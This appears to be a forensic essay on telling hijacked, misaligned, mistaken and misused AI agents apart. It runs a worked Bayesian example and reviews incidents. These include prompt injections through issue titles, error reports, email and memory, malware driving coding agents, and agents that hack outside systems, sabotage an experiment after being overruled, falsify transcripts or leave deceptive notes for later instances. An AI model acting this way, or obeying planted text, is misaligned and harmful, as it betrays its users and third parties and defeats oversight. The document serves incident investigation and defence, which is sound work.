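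The label may be more useful to an investigator as evidence than as a defence. The attack in the experiment required only permission to upload a document, which a company might give to a supplier, a customer or its own compliance staff. Knowing who uploaded the false policy, and why, would help the team decide between a hijacking, a malicious employee and a careless one. The researchers' term for the result, "induced misalignment", does not distinguish between these cases, and it suggests a fault in the model's aims when the model was following what it took to be company rules. An "external" label alone would not distinguish between them either, so the store should also record the uploader's account. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can summarise an external document and save the summary as an internal one, which removes the label.

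### Misattribution and the wrong repair

Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned with how misattribution affects the response. A team may retrain a model when it should have quarantined a document, or strengthen a filter on the agent's outputs when the problem was what the agent could retrieve. It may also blame the user's request when the decisive text came from a tool. In the experiment's scenario, retraining would be worse than doing nothing, because the company would record the problem as fixed while the false policy stayed in the store.

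The survey traces the confusion to records that contain only the final answer or action. An investigator could use a retrieval log to see which document matched the agent's query, and the assembled context to see whether the software presented that document as evidence, a preference or an instruction. According to the survey, the investigator needs both before attributing a failure to the model or choosing a repair. A company can give users a summary that protects other people's privacy, provided its internal records keep the detail.

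Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame a planted document for behaviour caused by the model. An updated model can change an agent's behaviour across many tasks at once, and according to the survey, people may mistake the change for an ordinary limitation unless they know which version was running. A team that had read about poisoned memories might instead spend weeks searching a document store for a planted policy that was never there.

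The survey adds no evidence for the experiment's finding, which it reports in one sentence without repeating the test or examining the figures. There appears to be no independent replication or published reply. The experiment's paper is still a preprint under review, and the researchers plan to release their code and documents only after it is accepted. Almost all the results come from LangGraph with a ChromaDB store, although four of five policies also worked in a small trial on AutoGen. The models were small even at the time, and larger ones might flag a doubtful policy more often or follow it more closely. The difference between runs with and without the document is the result most likely to hold up, because it appeared in all five models and doesn't depend on any of the attribution methods.

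## Ruling out a misaligned agent and a careless one

The manufacturer's team has to consider four explanations. An outsider may have hijacked the agent with a planted document. The agent may be misaligned and have sent the contracts to pursue an aim nobody gave it. It may have made a mistake, either by misreading a sound request or by following a bad instruction from someone entitled to give it, such as the old line about the law firm. Or its own user may have misused it by telling it to take the contracts. Human carelessness, such as failing to remove that old line, usually belongs with the mistakes.

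### What each explanation predicts

The team can put the same five questions to the evidence and see which explanation fits the answers best.

| Question | Hijacked | Misaligned | Mistaken | Misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instruction? | An outsider | Nobody, or the agent | Someone entitled to, or nobody | The user |
| Who gains? | The writer of the text | Often nobody outside the task | Usually nobody | The user |
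| Does the behaviour persist without the suspect text? | Usually not | Usually | Until someone corrects the error | While the user keeps asking |
| Does it recur in other deployments? | Where agents read the same text | Where the same model meets similar conditions | Where the set-up has the same error | Where the same user has access |
| Did the agent do more than the instruction asked? | Sometimes | Often, if there was an instruction at all | It may have misapplied it | Sometimes |

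The last question is the least reliable, because agents improvise under any of these explanations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Rob Schuett of the insider-risk vendor DTEX describes a misuse test in which his team told an agent called Hermes to find specific sensitive files on a company computer and send them to a phone over the messaging service Telegram. Hermes packed the files into an archive and split it to get under Telegram's size limit. In another run Telegram failed, and the agent uploaded the data to a public file-sharing site without being asked. Every action ran under the employee's credentials and looked normal. Schuett doesn't give the number of runs, and his employer sells monitoring products, but one such run is enough to show that an agent can exceed an instruction while still serving the person who gave it.

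If the prompts survive, misuse is also the easiest explanation to check. In the purchasing case, the buyer asked only for a price comparison. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a misuse of its models in which the attackers gave the instructions themselves, so they did not need to hijack someone else's agent.

### A worked example with invented numbers

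Suppose the team sets misuse aside for now and starts with prior probabilities of 0.2 for hijacking, 0.1 for misalignment and 0.7 for a mistake. It then takes account of one fact, that the contracts went to an unknown outside address. The team judges this fairly likely if an outsider hijacked the agent (0.6), unlikely if the agent is misaligned (0.05) and less likely still if it made a mistake (0.02), since a mistaken agent would usually send files to somebody the company knows. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

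posterior = (prior × likelihood) / sum of (prior × likelihood) over all explanations

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.86 |
| Misaligned | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Mistaken | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.139 | 1.00 |

A mistake began as by far the most probable explanation and ends at one in ten, because the address is 30 times as likely under hijacking. The result depends on the priors, though. If the team changes the prior for hijacking and keeps misalignment and mistakes in the same proportion to each other, the answers are:

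| Prior for hijacking | Hijacked | Misaligned | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Hijacking remains more likely than not as long as its prior probability is above about 0.04. A team that can defend a prior well above that figure doesn't need to settle on an exact value.

The likelihoods are also debatable. In one incident discussed below, a Claude model registered a disposable email account and set up its own collection point for stolen credentials, so an unknown address may belong to the agent. Raising the likelihood under misalignment from 0.05 to 0.3 gives probabilities of 0.73 for hijacking, 0.18 for misalignment and 0.09 for a mistake.

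Leaving out an explanation can distort the answer more than estimating a likelihood poorly. Suppose the buyer's prompt is missing, so the team has to allow for misuse. It gives misuse a prior of 0.1, taken from the prior for a mistake, and a likelihood of 0.6, because a thief would also use an address the company didn't recognise. The probability of hijacking falls to 0.61 and that of misuse rises to 0.30. The address may count strongly against a mistake, but it is poor evidence for choosing between hijacking and misuse.

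Further evidence can reverse the result. In the original example, if the team found the address in the old system-prompt line, it might put the chance of that finding at 0.3 for a mistake and 0.01 for each of the other two explanations. The posteriors would become 0.22 for hijacking, 0.01 for misalignment and 0.77 for a mistake. The team has to judge each new likelihood in light of the evidence it has already counted. For example, an unrecognised address and a domain registered last week are partly the same evidence, so multiplying their likelihoods as if they were independent would overstate the strength of the evidence.

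### What is known about base rates

Nobody appears to have measured the priors this calculation needs, which are the shares of harmful actions by deployed agents that come from hijacking, misalignment, mistakes and misuse. The Trellix survey's figure of 28 per cent for "AI or autonomous systems" combines all four causes.

The 2026 figures include 44 incidents documented by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In each, a major developer's agent went against what its user wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. This count does not give a rate without the number of runs in which nothing happened.

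The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, with at least one in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in 1 of its 35. The five other models had none in 44 runs. But AISI had given the agents a difficult hacking task and open internet access, without the cyber classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. A purchasing agent comparing price lists works in very different conditions.

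In an assessment published in September, Anthropic reports four incidents from a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. The resulting rate is tiny but not very meaningful, because many of those transcripts came from work in which the model had no comparable opportunity to do harm. An earlier scan of about 141,000 runs had also missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident.

These are all rates of misbehaviour per run, but the team needs to know what proportion of leaks each cause accounts for. Misalignment could be rare per run and still explain many leaks if hijackings and mistakes were rarer. In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of 18 incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) warn that their collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. They excluded misuse directed by humans and describe deployed agents as almost unstudied. For now, the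 sensible course is to try a range of priors, as in the table above, and report whether the conclusion holds across that range.

### Misbehaviour with no outside attacker

The usual reference for AI agents as malicious insiders is Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study, in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the models sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information when threatened with replacement. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account, which says agentic misalignment occurs when models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and attributes the behaviour to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion or error. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real deployments.

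A follow-up in summer 2026, which Lemieux and Abouzeid also summarise, found more varied behaviour. In one invented scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 transfer from investors in some runs and warned the investors in others. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, was overruled by people, and inserted blank data to make the experiment appear to have worked. It did so covertly in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so 11 in 20 is not an estimate of how often Gemini sabotages work. The GPT-5.5 result matters more to an investigator because it shows that a model that behaves well in one rerun may behave badly in the next.

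*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that passes every test before deployment and goes wrong only in new conditions. The manufacturer could not use test results to rule out such an agent. The definition is too narrow for an investigator because it excludes misaligned agents detected during testing, and the best-documented cases of 2026 happened during tests.

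In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main driver was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had already worked out the secret codes, or flags, that counted as answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

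AISI's agents were also trying to complete a task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Anthropic's four incidents took place in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

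In all three groups of incidents, the agent's actions benefited its assigned task, and in most the agent had met an obstacle first. In the purchasing case, by contrast, the buyer's agent had everything it needed and completed the summary, and sending eleven contracts to a stranger did not help the comparison. This counts against the kind of misalignment involved in the 2026 incidents, though the agent could still have had a hidden aim unrelated to the task.

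It seems right to classify those agents as misaligned, since their developers did not intend them to complete the task regardless of harm to third parties. Anthropic also uses the word for its own incidents. Some people would hesitate to use it, because humans had chosen the agents' goals and only the methods were unintended.

### Confidence in who acted and confidence in why

Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence that an autonomous agent performed each action and, separately, their confidence in the stated reason. They give the second a high rating only in cases with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

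| Incident | Who acted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | High | Medium, contested |
| Anthropic's four evaluation incidents | High | Medium, revised |
| AISI's unsanctioned actions | High | Medium, "mixed picture" |

Of the 16 entries in their list, 13 have a high rating for who acted, but only one has a high rating for why. That one is a set of academic experiments on pricing agents, in which the researchers could vary the conditions. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but explanations of why they did it differ. Hugging Face's forensic team inferred that the agents were looking for reference solutions, while METR emphasises the scorer. The ratings are two researchers' judgments, based largely on what developers chose to publish.

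Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) shows that the second rating can change a great deal while the first stays the same. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been given false information about internet access, and in their written reasoning they repeatedly described the real systems as simulated. Anthropic took this to mean that they had acted on an honest, and arguably reasonable, false belief.

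In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and identified biased reasoning and recklessness as two forms of misalignment in the models. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. In recklessness, it keeps pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

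The July report presented it as encouraging that an internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. This result justified the report's warning against reading too much into three uncontrolled cases.

### Telling a mistake from misalignment

Anthropic changed its assessment partly because of a set of experiments that other investigators could imitate. The researchers took the transcript of an incident, edited the evidence shortly before a harmful action, and had the model continue from that point many times. If an agent acted because of a mistake, correcting the mistake should prevent the action.

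Correcting Claude Opus 4.7 mostly worked once the researchers had identified the right mistake. The model had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it. In replays of the original transcript, it acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a domain registration record showing that the business was years old left the figure at about 67 per cent. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to about 23 per cent, and in almost all of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. A direct note from the operator cut the figure to zero. The model had already identified the company as real, but it acted on the wrong assumption that it had permission and never checked.

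Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. It had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while writing that the registry was simulated. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to this plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

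These results put Opus 4.7 nearer to the mistaken end and Mythos 5 nearer to the misaligned end, although both models worked under the same kind of misconfiguration. Calling both "mistaken" because both reports mention a false belief would hide this difference. Even so, Anthropic calls Opus 4.7's attack reckless, and an employee who copied strangers' data without asking whether she was allowed to would be careless at best.

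The purchasing team could run a similar test after removing the hidden sentence. If the agent still leaked contracts, the team could correct the old line in the system prompt and see whether the leaks stopped. The correction should be mild at first, because a forceful order not to send any contracts might stop a misaligned agent too. A correction placed early in a long session may fail even with an agent that made an honest mistake. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent if the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

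Such replays start from a transcript that already contains the agent's misconduct, which may encourage it to continue, so Anthropic also simulated the whole exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The automated system that ran these tests was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high, but the set-up alone can't easily explain the gap between models facing the same scenario.

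Human carelessness and an agent's misalignment can both contribute to the same incident. Anthropic's instructions never specified which systems were in scope. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was broken. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine. The people who built the test bear much of the fault, and Anthropic is less concerned about that model than about the others.

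AISI's runs allow a better check on the same question because only some had a faulty prompt. That prompt left the agent believing no legitimate solution existed, which probably pushed it towards illegitimate ones. But the agent also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so AISI concludes that the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour. The manufacturer could make the same comparison by checking whether the agent ever leaked documents in departments whose system prompt lacked the old line.

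### Instructions that agents write for themselves or each other

Software for long tasks often replaces the earlier work in an agent's context with a summary. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount an OpenAI report that instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, used these summaries to tell later instances to conceal mistakes, and that the later instances often complied. One instance proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". OpenAI's monitoring, which covered 20 per cent of the samples, caught this six weeks later, and the company suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards in training. Another OpenAI model inserted instructions into 27 summaries, including a persona free of the roles that bind other chatbots.

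The agent is not a compromised insider here, because no outsider was involved and it therefore fails the second condition of the membership test. To an investigator, though, this could look exactly like memory poisoning, since the agent's notes contain an instruction that no user or deployer wrote and the agent follows it in a later session. Removing the note might well stop the behaviour, in which case a replay would show that the note was necessary, and a test with clean memory would suggest that the model was not at fault.

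The team can avoid the error by treating the note as an action and looking for its cause. It should find the session in which the agent wrote the note and check what the agent had read by then. If the session contained a supplier's document with a similar instruction, the agent may have copied it, and hijacking remains the better explanation. If the session contained no such instruction, and the agent writes similar notes when the team reruns it, misalignment becomes more likely.

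Agents can also take instructions from other agents. METR found that one agent in the Hugging Face incident sent hundreds of assignments on the message board, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Someone with only one of those nine transcripts would see an instruction from a writer with no authority, followed by the harmful action. It would look like a hijacking until they learned that the writer was another of OpenAI's own agents.

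The AISI incident included the opposite arrangement, in which an agent planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI tools might pick them up. If one of those tools had belonged to the manufacturer and followed the instructions, it would have been a hijacked agent, and the outsider would have been someone else's misaligned agent. The same event would then be correctly classified as a hijacking for the manufacturer and as misalignment for the organisation running the other agent.

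### When an injection meets an existing tendency

Even if the leak would not have happened without the hidden sentence, that sentence may not explain everything the agent did. Suppose the outsider used it to request one contract, and the agent sent eleven and then deleted the sent messages. The outsider caused the incident but did not ask for the other ten contracts or the deletion. The agent may have taken those extra steps because its model was unusually compliant or reckless.

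Anthropic's replays show that the same text can strongly affect one model and not another. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, fresh runs of Mythos 5 held back from publishing only about 23 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. That case involved no injection, but the same comparison would work for a hijacking. If several models leaked the contracts after reading the hidden sentence, the sentence would be the main thing to explain. If only the deployed model did so, and also deleted the messages, its own tendencies would deserve a closer look.

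The team should also give the deployed agent a harmless task with an obstacle, such as a locked folder, and no injected text. If the agent bypasses the lock without permission, it has a problem that removing the price list won't fix. If it stops and asks the buyer, it is less likely to have had this tendency before the injection, though a single task can't rule that out.

The agent still belongs in the compromised class if the action satisfies the four conditions. Anything it did beyond what the outsider asked needs its own entry in the record, because it calls for a different repair. That excess alone does not justify calling the agent misaligned. Schuett's test agent, for example, did more than its user asked while trying to get the files to him.

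### False blame and unreliable explanations

Once people know that agents can be hijacked, an employee who stole the contracts can blame an injection. She could have told the agent to send them and later added a sentence in white text to the supplier's price list. The records the team has already secured should expose most such attempts. The sentence would be missing from the original email attachment, the file's version history would date the change after the leak, and the agent's context would contain her request instead of the hidden sentence. A replay would not reliably expose her, because a well-written injection might make the agent leak the contracts even if it was absent during the incident. The team therefore has to establish that the text was present when the agent acted before testing whether it could have caused the leak.

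If she added the sentence before the agent read it, the injection is genuine and the replay result is correct. Only the file's history or other evidence about the writer would show that she is a malicious insider.

An agent can also report an injection that never happened. If the team asks a leading question, such as "Did the price list tell you to send the contracts?", the model may agree without any basis. The team can check the tool results, which should contain the alleged instruction if the claim is true. It should also compare those results with the original file, because transcripts can be falsified. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had devised a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications. AISI's agent edited its earlier activity on a public site when somebody challenged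 it. Anthropic found no such concealment in its four incidents.

An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence even when nobody is trying to falsify it. Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed them one at a time to separate instances of the model. The instances judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1 per cent. Answers to later questions depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent when the researchers described its answer as a private note. Opus 4.7 initially claimed to have permission for its attack in 75 per cent of replies, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

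Written reasoning can mislead software in the same way. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning included claims that the setting was a simulation, which led the monitor to rule out harm. It flagged about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed. Discarding the reasoning altogether would be a mistake, however, because for the internal research model it was the only part of the transcript that gave the monitor anything to flag.

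Anthropic nevertheless says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of the replays, which are sensitive to how someone edits the transcript. That warning is fair, but the written reasoning misled the company in July. An investigator would do better to reconstruct the actions first, from the tool calls and the mail server, and then read the agent's reasoning for explanations to test.

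## Classifying documented hijackings

The purchasing case is invented, so it can include every detail the argument needs. In published incidents, some records have been deleted, and the accounts often come from companies defending their own conduct or researchers who sell security products. Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 show how well the membership test works with such evidence, especially its requirement that an outsider's instruction caused the action.

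### The flaw a researcher found at Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editors or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the "issues" (bug reports and requests) that people post on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. Claude read each issue's title as part of its prompt and could run commands on the temporary machine where the sorting job ran.

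*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an issue title containing instructions could make Claude, Cline's triage agent, install software chosen by an attacker. The agent had no permission to publish releases, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built Cline's nightly versions. Code running on the triage machine could plant files in the cache for that job to pick up. The nightly job held the keys for publishing to npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.

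Khan tried only the opening step, on his own copy of the project and with his own Anthropic account. Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt. These tests were not hijackings, because Khan was the deployer of that copy and could give Claude any instructions he liked. They are still good evidence that the planted instruction caused the installation. A triage agent has almost no reason to install a stranger's package unless its context contains an instruction to do so, so the installation rate without one was probably close to zero.

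Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried three more times over the next five weeks to get an answer, and published on 9 February. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of publication.

### What the attacker did at Cline

By then somebody else had tried the flaw on the real project. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, investigated with help from an AI tool and recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown person had opened it on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post, with a title copied from Khan's tests, which anyone could read because he had run them in a public repository. About five minutes later the same person closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

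On 17 February, someone used a stolen npm key to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined. The version stayed available for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

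Rizwan says that no malicious code reached users and nobody took their data. Cline compared its releases since December with its source code and build records, and found no other unauthorised version. Bargury objects to the company's low severity rating. Both have a point. The actual harm was an unwanted program on some developers' machines, but the same key would have let its holder publish something much worse.

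The exposed npm key should not have worked by then, but after Khan's post Cline had deleted the wrong key and checked the result on a management page that didn't list the exposed one. When Khan passed on an anonymous claim that the keys were still valid, the company replied that it had revoked them all. The failure to revoke the key was human negligence and happened after Cline had removed the triage agent, so it needs its own entry in the incident record.

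The accounts differ on how firmly they connect the issue title to the tampered release. Rizwan says an attacker "could" take the route through the triage agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the key. Khan noticed that nightly jobs which failed between 31 January and 3 February showed signs of a cache-tampering tool he had written and released, but he could not tell whether the intruder had got in through the triage agent.

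Bargury is more confident. He attributes both the theft and the release to the person who opened the issue, and he rates his confidence as high. The recovered title strongly supports his claim that this person tried the injection. However, his summary dates the theft of the keys to the minute the issue appeared, which is too early. The nightly job ran at about 02:00 UTC and the issue appeared at 03:51, so the keys could not have leaked by this route for another 22 hours. The theft more likely happened around 31 January, when the suspicious failures began, because the same account kept opening test issues until then.

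Neither Bargury nor Rizwan cites the triage agent's log for 28 January, which would have recorded whether Claude installed the package. Without it, the public evidence shows that the title was aimed at the agent and that Claude tended to obey such titles, which is enough to call a hijacking probable.

The Cline incident involved two harmful actions that should be classified separately. If Claude ran the outsider's code, it was a deceived insider. It would have used command access that Cline had given it to do what the outsider wanted, and Khan's tests support the view that the outsider's issue title caused this. The person who published the release was an impostor using a stolen key, and no agent took part in that step. A team that classified the whole incident by the release alone would look for a leaked password and might never read the issue titles.

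Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point, because the added software was harmless. Good intentions would not change the classification, because the intruder still needed Cline's authority to give its agent instructions.

Rizwan's post-mortem also contains a possible objection to the insider label. He writes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". On that view, there was no trusted insider to deceive, because any GitHub user could already run commands. The comparison is a fair warning to anyone designing such a system, but it leaves out Claude's cooperation, which matters after an incident. A stranger with real command access would not have needed that cooperation, and a different model or a different title might have produced a refusal.

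### Nx and the use of an agent by malware

The compromise of Nx in August 2025 also began with a title. Nx is a set of software-building tools that developers install about 6 million times a week. According to the company's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an attacker proposed a code change with shell commands in its title. A workflow meant to check titles passed the text unsafely to the shell, the program that executes typed commands, and the shell ran them.

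No language model was involved at this stage. Developers can fix such a flaw much as they fixed SQL injection. Cline could not have fixed its triage agent that way, because the agent's job required it to interpret titles.

At Nx, as at Cline, the publisher was an impostor. The attacker stole Nx's npm key and used it on 26 August to publish malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. Nx's normal releases carry a cryptographic record of the pipeline that built them. The malicious versions had none, so the company knew that somebody had bypassed the pipeline, and it worked backwards from the leaked key.

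The next stage, on developers' own machines, is harder to classify. Installing the package ran a script that collected access keys. The script also looked for three command-line coding agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q). If it found any, it started them with their permission checks switched off and told them to search for files worth stealing.

Security firms have mostly described the agents as tools. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites a researcher who calls the method an evolution of "living off the land", in which attackers abuse trusted programs already installed. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups the Nx malware with other malware that carries prompts for a model.

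Read literally, the membership test contradicts them. The agents had legitimate access to the developer's files, and an outsider with no authority wrote the prompt that caused the search, which served his aim. The script arguably impersonated a developer to her own agent. The attacker in the Arup case also pretended to be someone entitled to give orders, and few people would describe the employee as a tool.

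The two outsiders started with very different access, though. The Arup attacker could not move the money himself and needed an employee who could. The Nx script was already running under the developer's account and could open the same files as the agent. The agent contributed some judgment about which files looked valuable, but no additional access. Impostor is the better class for this part of the incident too, with the agent listed among his tools.

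The membership test must therefore also require that the hijacked agent gave the outsider access he did not already have. Cline's triage agent did so, because the person who wrote the title had no other way to run commands on that machine. The answer for Nx would also change if the script had sent orders to a company agent with access to a contracts folder that the developer couldn't open. An impostor would then be using the developer's account, and the company agent would be a deceived insider.

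The pattern of damage supports treating the coding agents as tools. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed publicly, including over 2,000 verified secrets. The attacker then used the leaked keys to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. The script had taken the most useful keys without an agent's help.

The agents contributed little to the attack, and almost all of the harm would have occurred without them. About half of the victims had at least one agent installed, and many of these agents were badly configured. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs. Refusals became more common when the attacker reworded the prompt to describe the search as an authorised security test. Gemini's default limits on which folders it may read stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the agent searched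 only the Nx folder and listed harmless files. Wiz judges that the AI part of the attack succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and it found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in 20,000 stolen files.

An investigator with only one affected laptop could easily conclude, wrongly, that the developer had misused the agent. The agent's session log might contain a request, made under her login, to search her files for passwords. To discover the role of the package's installation script, the investigator would have to find out which program had started the agent.

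### The planted error reports sent through Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and applications. A site publishes a key that lets any visitor's browser send crash reports but not read them. Anyone who finds the key can therefore submit a fake error report.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how the company sent invented errors containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving them. When a developer asked a coding agent to look into unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the command in it on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents affected. It also explains that firewalls and similar controls missed the attack because every step in it was authorised, as was every step in the manufacturer's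 mail logs.

Tenet counted 2,388 organisations as exposed and saw "100+ agents" act on the planted errors. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's Barak Sternberg, gives the second figure as more than 100 organisations. Tenet's written wording is the more cautious claim, because one organisation can run many agents. The 85 per cent success rate that The Next Web quotes comes from controlled tests, so it does not show what share of the exposed organisations had agents that would have acted on the errors. Dividing 100 by 2,388 would not give that share either, because Tenet may not have tested every exposed organisation.

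Whether the tests were hijackings depends on consent. Tenet calls them "controlled testing", while CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes several Fortune 500 companies as compromised. If an organisation had agreed to take part, Tenet had authority to plant the report and there was no outsider in the relevant sense. If it had not agreed, its agent was a deceived insider even though the test did no damage. Tenet lists cloud keys, login credentials and the addresses of private code among the things an attacker could have reached, which is potential harm rather than theft. A criminal who sent the same report would have met every condition of the membership test.

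Tenet also instructed the agents in their system prompts to distrust anything a tool returned, but they still ran the command. Sternberg told TechSpective that when an agent investigating a problem finds what looks like a solution, it treats the solution as its own finding rather than as outside input. This is an interpretation by a vendor with products to sell, and the failed warnings alone do not prove it.

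If Sternberg is right, the agent's written reasoning could mislead an investigator. The outsider's instruction would appear there as the agent's own idea, and a team that relied on it might classify the incident as a mistake made while carrying out a vague request. The tool result would contain the command, and Sentry's records might help establish whether the report came from a real crash. The case also supports counting a planted false statement as an instruction, as the membership test does, because an invented diagnosis worked without any open demand that the agent change its task.

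### EchoLeak, ServiceNow and text planted in memory

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. An outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email along with genuine documents, follow the instructions, and place private data in a link that carried it out of the company. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, but in a real attack Copilot would have been a deceived insider, because the sender could not otherwise read the employee's files.

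The ServiceNow case adds a second agent. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, and its agents can pass work to one another. In November 2025 researchers at the security firm AppOmni showed that text planted in a record could lead an agent with a harmless task to bring in a more capable one, which could then copy or change sensitive data. The agents worked with the permissions of whoever had started the task, so if an administrator's agent read text planted by a junior user, it could act on that text with the administrator's rights.

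AppOmni reported a demonstration. In a real incident, the classification would depend on who planted the text. If a customer planted it through a public form, the agents would be deceived insiders. If an employee did, the employee would be a malicious insider. The agent that caused the harm might never have received the original text, only a request from another agent. It seems right to treat an outsider's instruction as the outsider's however many agents relay it, since otherwise an attacker could keep an incident out of the compromised class by adding one more agent to the chain.

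In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies were trying to plant text in the memory of AI assistants. Some websites had a button that asked an assistant to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. The outsiders in this case were more ordinary, and the access they tried to use was the assistant's ability to write to the user's stored memory.

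These companies lacked authority to create a lasting preference, because the user had asked only for a summary. The practice still looks like advertising, since the companies wanted recommendations. Microsoft's count shows that companies tried to influence assistants, but to establish causation an investigator would still have to connect a planted note with a particular recommendation. If the manufacturer's agent ranked a supplier first because of such a note, the supplier's marketing department would be the outsider and the agent a deceived insider. The harm might be an overpriced contract, which few security teams would think to investigate.

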